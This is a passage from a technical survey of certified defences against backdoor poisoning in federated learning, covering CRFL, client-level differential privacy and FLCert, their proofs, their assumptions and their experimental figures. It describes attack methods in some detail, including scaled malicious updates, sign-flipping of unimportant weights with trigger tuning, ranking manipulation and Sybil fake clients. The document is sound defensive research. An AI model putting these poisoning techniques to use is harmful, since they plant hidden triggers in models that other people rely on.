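This radius limits the trigger on each poisoned training example, whereas RAB's radius limits the total change over all of them. This per-example radius is inversely proportional to the number of attackers and to their scaling factor, so doubling either halves it. If the number of clients doubles and the data is still equally divided, each attacker's weight halves and the radius doubles.

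The next table applies the formula to Xie and colleagues' default settings for MNIST. Each of the 20 clients takes 30 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. The trigger appears in 5% of the examples in an attacker's batches, and the noise level is 0.01. The attack comes in round 10, when the clipping limit is 3, which gives $L \approx 4.1$. The vote shares are $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$, and $\kappa = 1$.

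| Malicious clients | Update not scaled | Scaled by 10 | Scaled by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 1.29 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.026 |

By default, the experiments used one attacker, a scaling factor of 10 and a trigger of length 0.1, which is well within the radius of 1.29. That radius would cover turning one pixel from black to white in every poisoned image. It is this large because the attacker gets only 30 small training steps in one round. At these vote shares, the noise can mask a shift of only 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.008, in a parameter vector whose length can be up to 3.

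### How much do clean rounds help?

Clipping keeps the clean and poisoned models within a distance of $2C$ of each other. Adding noise to both makes their distributions overlap, so the server partly forgets which model it started from. Xie and colleagues prove that each clean round multiplies the divergence by at most

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{C}{\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

The fraction $\kappa$ is the product of these factors over all the rounds after the attack. It depends very strongly on the ratio of the clipping limit to the noise.

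| Clip-to-noise ratio $C/\sigma$ | Divergence left after 1 round | After 50 rounds | Increase in radius after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.0000005% | About 14,000 times |
| 2 | 95.4% | 9.7% | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 99.7% | 87% | 7% |
| 5 | 99.99994% | 99.997% | Almost none |

After 50 clean rounds, about a tenth of the divergence remains with a ratio of 2, and almost all of it with a ratio of 5.

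A ratio as low as 2 is hard to use, because $C$ limits the length of the whole model while $\sigma$ applies to each parameter separately. Xie and colleagues' MNIST classifier has 7,840 weights, so the length of the noise vector is about $\sqrt{7840}\,\sigma \approx 89\sigma$. If $C = 2\sigma$, the noise is about 44 times as long as the largest permitted model. The forgetting also reduces any difference between two starting models, including the difference between a well-trained model and an untrained one.

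In the experiments, the ratio was never below 200, so clean rounds added nothing to the radius. Xie and colleagues observed that longer training didn't increase the largest radius, and attributed this to numerical problems in computing $\Phi$. More precise arithmetic wouldn't have helped. At a ratio of 200, each round's factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-8000}$, so no realistic number of rounds would noticeably increase the radius.

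### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a convex loss, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but neural networks generally don't. In a network, a small shift in one round can lead later training to a quite different model. Xie and colleagues also note that nobody has an efficient way to calculate $L$ for general neural networks.

The certificate also assumes that malicious clients train on altered data in the prescribed way and then multiply the update by at most $b$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker can send any parameters. In the MNIST example, such an attacker could move the shared model by up to 6, which is twice the clipping limit and 600 standard deviations of the noise. Clipping the shared model therefore gives no useful protection against an arbitrary update. The server would have to clip each client's update before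 averaging, as defences with client-level privacy do.

Even if the attacker follows the procedure, the server can't observe $m$, $b$ or $q$. It has to assume values for them, and the certificate is only as reliable as those assumptions. A defender who assumes a scaling factor of 10 when the attacker uses 100 will report a radius ten times too large.

All the attackers must send their malicious updates in the same round and behave honestly afterwards. This is unlikely if they control even a small share of the clients. With 1% malicious clients and 30 clients chosen at random per round, the chance that no malicious client takes part in 50 consecutive rounds is about 3 in 10 million. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that clients keep updating federated models after deployment, which gives an attacker more chances to take part.

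The clean run in the proof also differs from ordinary clean training. There, the malicious clients still multiply their updates by $b$, although their data has no trigger. Xie and colleagues argue that this is harmless because it only amounts to a higher learning rate on clean data. For logistic regression, they calculate $L$ only for changes to the inputs, not the labels. Their attackers also changed the labels of poisoned examples to the target class, so the clean run keeps those wrong labels, as in RAB's certificate.

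The proof also doesn't match how CRFL votes. The divergence bound compares all the models that each training process could produce, over all draws of noise in every round. CRFL votes over noisy copies of the one model it trained, so only the final noise varies. For a convex loss, a simpler argument can fill this gap. Suppose the clean and poisoned runs draw the same noise in every round. With a small enough learning rate, training on the same data never moves two models further apart, so the final models are still at most $S$ apart. If the copies have as much noise as the server added in the attack round, this gives the same radius with $\kappa = 1$. To benefit from a smaller $\kappa$, the server would have to vote over many separate training runs.

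### Experiments with logistic regression

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on MNIST, on a larger set of handwritten digits and letters, and on 1.8 million loan records divided by US state. They used logistic regression for all three, so the loss was convex. The attackers added a small pattern to images and labelled them 0. In the loan data, the attackers raised the values of two features and changed the loan's status.

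In line with the formula, the certified radius shrank with more attackers, a larger share of poisoned examples or a larger scaling factor, and grew with more clients. More noise during training gave larger radii but lower accuracy. The noise in the final copies had little effect on accuracy. Certified accuracy was similar on test inputs with and without the trigger.

Some of the reported radii are probably too large. The formula for $L$ assumes that each input has a length of at most 1, which Xie and colleagues justify by scaling each feature to between 0 and 1. But an MNIST image scaled that way typically has a length of about 9. With that length, the same derivation would give an $L$ about seven times as large, which would reduce the radius of 1.29 to less than 0.2.

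Two of the comparisons raise further doubts. When Xie and colleagues increased the training noise, they kept the noise in the final copies at 0.01. The simpler argument for a single training run depends on the noise in the copies, so it doesn't support the larger radii. They also reported very large radii for RFA, which gives less weight to outliers when combining updates. The proof assumes that each honest client has the same weight in the clean and poisoned runs, so that the honest updates cancel when the two runs are compared. But RFA sets the weights according to the updates it receives, so a malicious update can change the weights of honest clients too.

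### A newer attack on neural networks

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL on neural networks with an attack that doesn't scale up its updates. The malicious client finds the roughly 1% of weights that matter least for ordinary accuracy and flips the signs of some of them to make the network react more strongly to the trigger. It also adjusts the trigger for the same purpose, then trains the model to associate the trigger with the target class.

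The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and four of the 20 clients were malicious. At a noise level of 0.001, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, while two earlier attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet. After 50 rounds on Tiny-ImageNet, training on triggered data alone succeeded 51% of the time, adding sign flips raised this to 71%, and also adjusting the trigger raised it to 99%.

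Fang and Chen then increased the noise until the calculated radius covered the trigger in every round. This stopped the attack in most rounds but nearly halved the model's accuracy on the main task compared with ordinary federated averaging. They still recommend CRFL as one of the two most helpful defences they tested, when accuracy is already high enough or matters less.

The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because it violates several of the theorem's assumptions. The networks' loss is not convex, the attackers can take part in many rounds, and they edit weights directly instead of only training on altered data. A radius calculated in this setting is therefore not a certificate, even when the noise stops the attack.

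### Repeated attacks

Xie and colleagues suggest that their method could also cover an attacker who returns at regular intervals. They would apply the divergence bound to each interval in turn, using the difference left by one attack as the starting point for the next. They don't work out a radius for this case.

Without help from the clean rounds, the radius would shrink quickly as the number of attacked rounds grew. In the convex case, $n$ equal attacks can all shift the model in the same direction, so the copies of a single trained model must mask a total shift of up to $nS$, which divides the radius by $n$. If the attacker in the MNIST example took part in 100 rounds instead of one, the radius would fall from 1.29 to about 0.013, roughly three brightness levels in a single pixel. Later rounds have higher clipping limits and therefore a larger $L$, which would reduce the radius further.

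For edge-case backdoors, Xie and colleagues propose treating the rare image as a full replacement for a clean training image. The trigger length is then the distance between the two images, typically about 10 for MNIST. In the table above, only the radius for a single attacker who doesn't scale the update is that large, and it doesn't cover a changed label or a second attack.

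## How many malicious clients can a federated model provably tolerate?

CRFL's certificate doesn't cover clients that send arbitrary updates or attack in many rounds. Two other methods do, and their certified radius is the number of malicious clients the model can tolerate. One trains the federated model with client-level differential privacy. The other trains many federated models on different groups of clients and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

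### Privacy for clients and for examples

Client-level differential privacy is DP-SGD with clients in place of training examples. In each round, the server picks $m$ clients at random, clips each client's update $\Delta_i$ to length $C$, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_i \text{clip}(\Delta_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

The server clips the updates, so the guarantee covers poisoned data, scaled updates and directly edited parameters. It also covers attackers who take part in every round, because the privacy calculation adds up a client's possible influence over the whole training run.

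With example-level privacy, each client runs DP-SGD on its own data, so the certificate counts poisoned examples rather than malicious clients. It holds only if malicious clients follow the procedure too. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* defends this assumption on the grounds that clients often run a fixed program supplied by the developer. The assumption is reasonable only if an attacker can feed bad data to the program but cannot replace it.

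With ten clients and the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, example-level privacy certified robustness to at most about 12 poisoned images, while client-level privacy places no limit on how many images a malicious client poisons.

### The certified number of clients

The certificate uses the models' confidence, meaning the probability that a model assigns to a class. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the average confidence in the top class and the runner-up over many random training runs. If training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for one client, group privacy extends the guarantee to $k$ clients, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ by

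$$\delta_k = \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^\varepsilon-1}\,\delta.$$

The attackers can then lower the top class to $e^{-k\varepsilon}(F_A - \delta_k)$ at worst, and raise the runner-up to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}F_B + \delta_k$. The prediction is safe as long as the first number is larger than the second. Solving for $k$ shows that this holds for every $k$ below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\log\frac{F_A(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}.$$

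For 200 clients, the paper sets $\delta = 0.0029$. With $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, $K$ is about 3.4, so the certificate covers three malicious clients. With $\varepsilon = 3$, $K$ is only about 1.5 even at perfect confidence, so the certificate covers one.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a larger $K$ for the same confidences, but it requires more noise, which lowers those confidences. The next table combines the formula with the paper's measured accuracies for the digits 0 and 1.

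| $\varepsilon$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | $K$ at 0.9 and 0.1 | $K$ at 0.99 and 0.01 | $K$ at 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 3.0 | 72.8% | 3.8 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.42 | 2.3 | 89.2% | 2.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.63 | 1.8 | 97.4% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.87 | 1.5 | 98.9% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2.83 | 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.28$, the formula would allow eight malicious clients, but models that are wrong a quarter of the time can't average the confidence this requires.

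### Experiments with 200 clients

The MNIST experiment divided the images of 0s and 1s evenly among 200 clients, 20 of whom took part in each round. Training lasted only three rounds. The largest certificates came at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and covered about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total, but many test images had smaller certificates. Estimating the average confidences required training 1,000 separate federated models.

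The other tasks required more noise. For airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, the certificates covered the most clients at $\varepsilon = 0.145$, where accuracy was 64%, compared with 82% without noise. These models were pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, then trained for a single federated round. On Sent140, a set of positive and negative tweets from 805 users, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.22. Accuracy was 55% at almost the same $\varepsilon$ and only 64% without noise. With all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the certified numbers of clients were small, because the models needed a larger $\varepsilon$ to stay reasonably accurate.

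In the paper's experiments, the best certificate also covered fewer malicious clients as the data became more uneven. When clients had different amounts of data and different mixtures of classes, the shared model became less accurate and the gap between its top two confidences narrowed.

A separate test on CIFAR-10 used 100 models to compare the certificates with four actual attacks, including backdoors and flipped labels with updates multiplied by 100.

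| Malicious clients | Certified accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.77$ | Certified accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.32$ | Lowest accuracy under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.7% | 48.5% | 85.1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 21.9% | 83.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.4% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 82.4% |

Ten malicious clients reduced the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging to 51%, while the private ensemble lost less than three percentage points. No certificate covered that many attackers. Several defences without certificates did about as well as the ensemble, including one that takes the median of each parameter across clients. Either the attacks were far from the worst possible or the certificate is very loose.

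### How firm is the figure of four?

The figure of four assumes that the average confidence over 1,000 models is exact. To allow for sampling error, the paper also calculates a version using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With 1,000 models and 99% confidence in each bound, this correction lowers $F_A$ and raises $F_B$ by 0.048 each. Even if all the models were completely certain, $K$ at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ would then be about 2.3, so the certificate would cover two clients.

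The calculation also assumes that changing one client moves the sum of the clipped updates by at most $C$. But taking over an honest client, like altering a training example in DP-SGD, can move the sum by $2C$, which weakens the privacy guarantee as much as halving the noise $\sigma$ would. By the paper's figures, halving $\sigma$ from 1.8 to 0.9 would raise $\varepsilon$ from 0.63 to between 1.9 and 2.8. $K$ would then be at most about 2, even with perfect confidence.

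The generic group rule fails to count much of the protection that the noise provides. With the same settings and a vote share of 0.99, the rough Gaussian estimate for DP-SGD gives about 24 clients instead of 3.4, before any correction for replaced updates. This estimate is crude for a run of three rounds and is not a certificate, but it suggests that exact accounting for groups could certify several times as many clients without changing the training.

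The number of malicious clients a model can provably tolerate also depends on the clipping limit $C$. On CIFAR-10 and Sent140, that number was highest for a variant that sets $C$ to the median length of the clients' updates. But the limit then depends on the clients' data, which, according to the paper, slightly weakens both the privacy guarantee and the certificate.

### Voting over groups of clients

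The second method is partition aggregation or bagging with clients in place of examples. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train each federated model on a random group of $g$ clients out of $n$ and let the models vote. As in bagging, the proof assumes that every model trained with a malicious client switches from the top class to the runner-up. If $k$ clients are malicious, the prediction is safe when

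$$p_A - p_B > 2\left(1 - \binom{n-k}{g}\Big/\binom{n}{g}\right).$$

The expression in the outer brackets is the share of possible groups that contain at least one malicious client. With 1,000 clients, groups of ten and 20 malicious clients, about 18% of groups are affected, so the winning label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. Cao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 malicious clients, using 500 models.

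*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with separate groups. The server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups by hashing its user ID, and each group trains its own model. As in partition aggregation, a lead of $2k+1$ votes certifies a prediction against $k$ malicious clients. No certificate can cover more than $N/2$ malicious clients.

With 1,000 clients and 500 groups, FLCert had a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST when 100 clients were malicious. This fell to 74% when the clients held uneven mixtures of digits. CRFL and ordinary federated averaging had 0% certified accuracy with just one malicious client, although CRFL's guarantee does not cover arbitrary updates.

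These results rely on very small groups. Each client holds about 60 images, so a group of two trains on about 120, which is enough to classify handwritten digits. The next table shows how group size limits the share of malicious clients that a unanimous vote can certify.

| Clients per group | Separate groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.4% |
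| 160 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Random groups have higher limits because several malicious clients often land in the same group. But the server must then estimate the vote shares by sampling, which takes many models. Random groups could not certify robustness to even one malicious client with 20 models on CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, or with 15 models on a dataset of phone sensor readings from 30 people. On the phone dataset, 500 models, each trained on two people's data, allowed certificates against up to eight malicious clients, but each person had to take part in about 33 training runs.

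The last row of the table shows FLCert's largest experiment, in which models predicted the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The users were split into 500 groups of about 160 each, so the certificate could cover at most 250 malicious users.

### The cost of the two methods

Voting over separate groups can avoid adding communication. In ordinary federated learning, each of the 1,000 MNIST clients would take part in 100 of 1,000 rounds. In FLCert, each could take part in the same number by joining all 100 rounds of its group's training. With this setting, certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 73%, compared with 74% after longer training. Small groups need fewer rounds because each model has less data to fit.

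The extra computation comes at prediction time, because every prediction requires running 500 models. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel. This is practical on a server but much less so on a phone, where many federated models are meant to run.

The certificate from client-level privacy requires many models at prediction time, and clients have to take part in 1,000 separate federated runs to train them. Each run reveals a little more about the clients' data. Under the simplest accounting rule, the $\varepsilon$ values add up, so 1,000 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ give a total of 630, which leaves no meaningful privacy. The certificate remains valid because it depends only on the $\varepsilon$ of a single run.

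A developer can limit the total privacy loss by training fewer models. On CIFAR-10, 70 models at $\varepsilon = 0.145$ each had a total $\varepsilon$ of about 10 and certified robustness to up to about four malicious clients. But the confidence level was only 80%, and a total $\varepsilon$ of 10 is still weak privacy protection for the clients.

### A 2025 attack on an ensemble

*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on a type of federated learning in which clients send rankings instead of parameter updates. Each client ranks the connections of a fixed random network by importance. The server adds up the rankings and keeps the most important connections. The attack concentrates on connections close to the cut-off, where a few malicious rankings can determine which ones the server keeps.

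On CIFAR-10 with the FLCert defence, the attack reduced the model's accuracy by 83% in relative terms when 10% of clients were malicious, and by 87% when 20% were. A model that started at 85%, the accuracy of ranking-based training without an attack, would fall to about 14% and 11%, respectively, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The result doesn't show that the certificate is wrong, because the tested system may have lacked the separation between groups that the proof requires. In FLCert's design, the groups never share a global model, but Gong and colleagues attribute the result to the attack gradually manipulating the global model, which then influences each local model. Even with full separation, a certificate against 10% malicious clients needs groups of at most five or six clients. With larger groups, malicious clients can influence most of the models, so a collapse is possible.

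In Cao and colleagues' tests on MNIST with 200 groups, the ensemble generally withstood known attacks better than a single model when many clients were malicious. With few or no malicious clients, a single model usually did as well or better.

### Fake clients

Both certificates express tolerance as a number of accounts, and an attacker may be able to create accounts with few resources. Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer could simulate many fake smartphones. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Sybil attack, in which one attacker or a small group controls many clients that work together.

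FLCert stops attackers from gaining extra influence by choosing their accounts. User IDs can't change after registration, so a client can't move between groups. An attacker could register many accounts and keep those that fall into different groups, but the proof already assumes this worst case.

The certificate does not limit how many accounts an attacker can register. If 1,000 honest clients train 500 models, an attacker who registers 500 well-placed fake clients can control every vote. The certificate's protection therefore depends on a registration system that makes fake accounts hard to create, for example by checking that each one belongs to a real device.

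### Trusting a server that sees the updates

Client-level privacy requires a trusted server, which sees every client's update before clipping it. A dishonest server could read private information from the updates, fail to add the noise, or replace the model. Voting over groups doesn't protect against a dishonest server either, since the same server trains all the models and counts the votes.

With secure aggregation, the server could no longer clip individual updates, and malicious clients wouldn't clip their own. To keep the certificate, the system would need a cryptographic way to check the length of an update without revealing it.

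Relying on the clients to add the noise is less of a problem. Suppose 20 clients are each supposed to add a twentieth of the required noise variance, but four are malicious and add none. The total noise still has 89% of its intended standard deviation, and the honest clients could add a little more to make up the difference. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* leaves the case where only honest clients add noise to future work.

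*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 papers on defences, classifies FLCert as a method whose server sees every client's update in full. The proof doesn't require this, because it works with any federated training method, including one where the server sees only the average of each group's updates. But encrypting the updates is almost useless when groups are small. For example, in a group of two, each client can subtract its own update from the change in the shared model and recover the other client's update exactly.

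Like partition aggregation, FLCert needs repeatable training for its exact guarantee, so Cao and colleagues fix all the random seeds. Training is easy to repeat in a simulation, but real phones lose their connection or run out of battery at unpredictable times.

### What share of clients is realistically malicious?

Many experiments assume that 20% of clients are malicious. Khan and colleagues call this a common benchmark and use it so that others can compare results, but it is not an estimate of how many clients attackers control in practice. They distinguish two kinds of deployment, in which very different shares of malicious clients are plausible.

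In some federated systems, up to about 100 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together. With ten hospitals, two compromised ones make up 20% of the clients. If the hospitals form five pairs, each pair trains a model, and all five models agree on a prediction, the majority vote is certified against two malicious hospitals. But each model then learns from only two hospitals' data, which removes much of the benefit of working together.

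In the second kind, thousands to billions of phones or other small devices take part, as in Google's keyboard predictions. Khan and colleagues note that this scale limits how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. Controlling 20% of a million phones would mean controlling 200,000, and even 0.1% would mean 1,000.

Certifying against 1,000 malicious phones would take at least 2,001 separate models that all agree, each trained on about 500 phones. Certifying against 200,000 would take more than 400,000 models, each trained on two or three phones. With client-level privacy and confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, the number of malicious clients tolerated, $K$, is at most about $2.3/\varepsilon$, so covering 1,000 clients would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0023. The MNIST experiment used an $\varepsilon$ more than 270 times as large.

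The choice of dataset also makes the published figures look better. Khan and colleagues found that about 30% of the defence papers they reviewed tested only on MNIST, which they consider naturally robust to poisoning. MNIST makes certification easier because models can learn its digits from very little data or despite heavy noise. FLCert's 10% and the 2% from client-level privacy both come from MNIST, so neither is a good guide to how many malicious clients a keyboard or medical model could tolerate.
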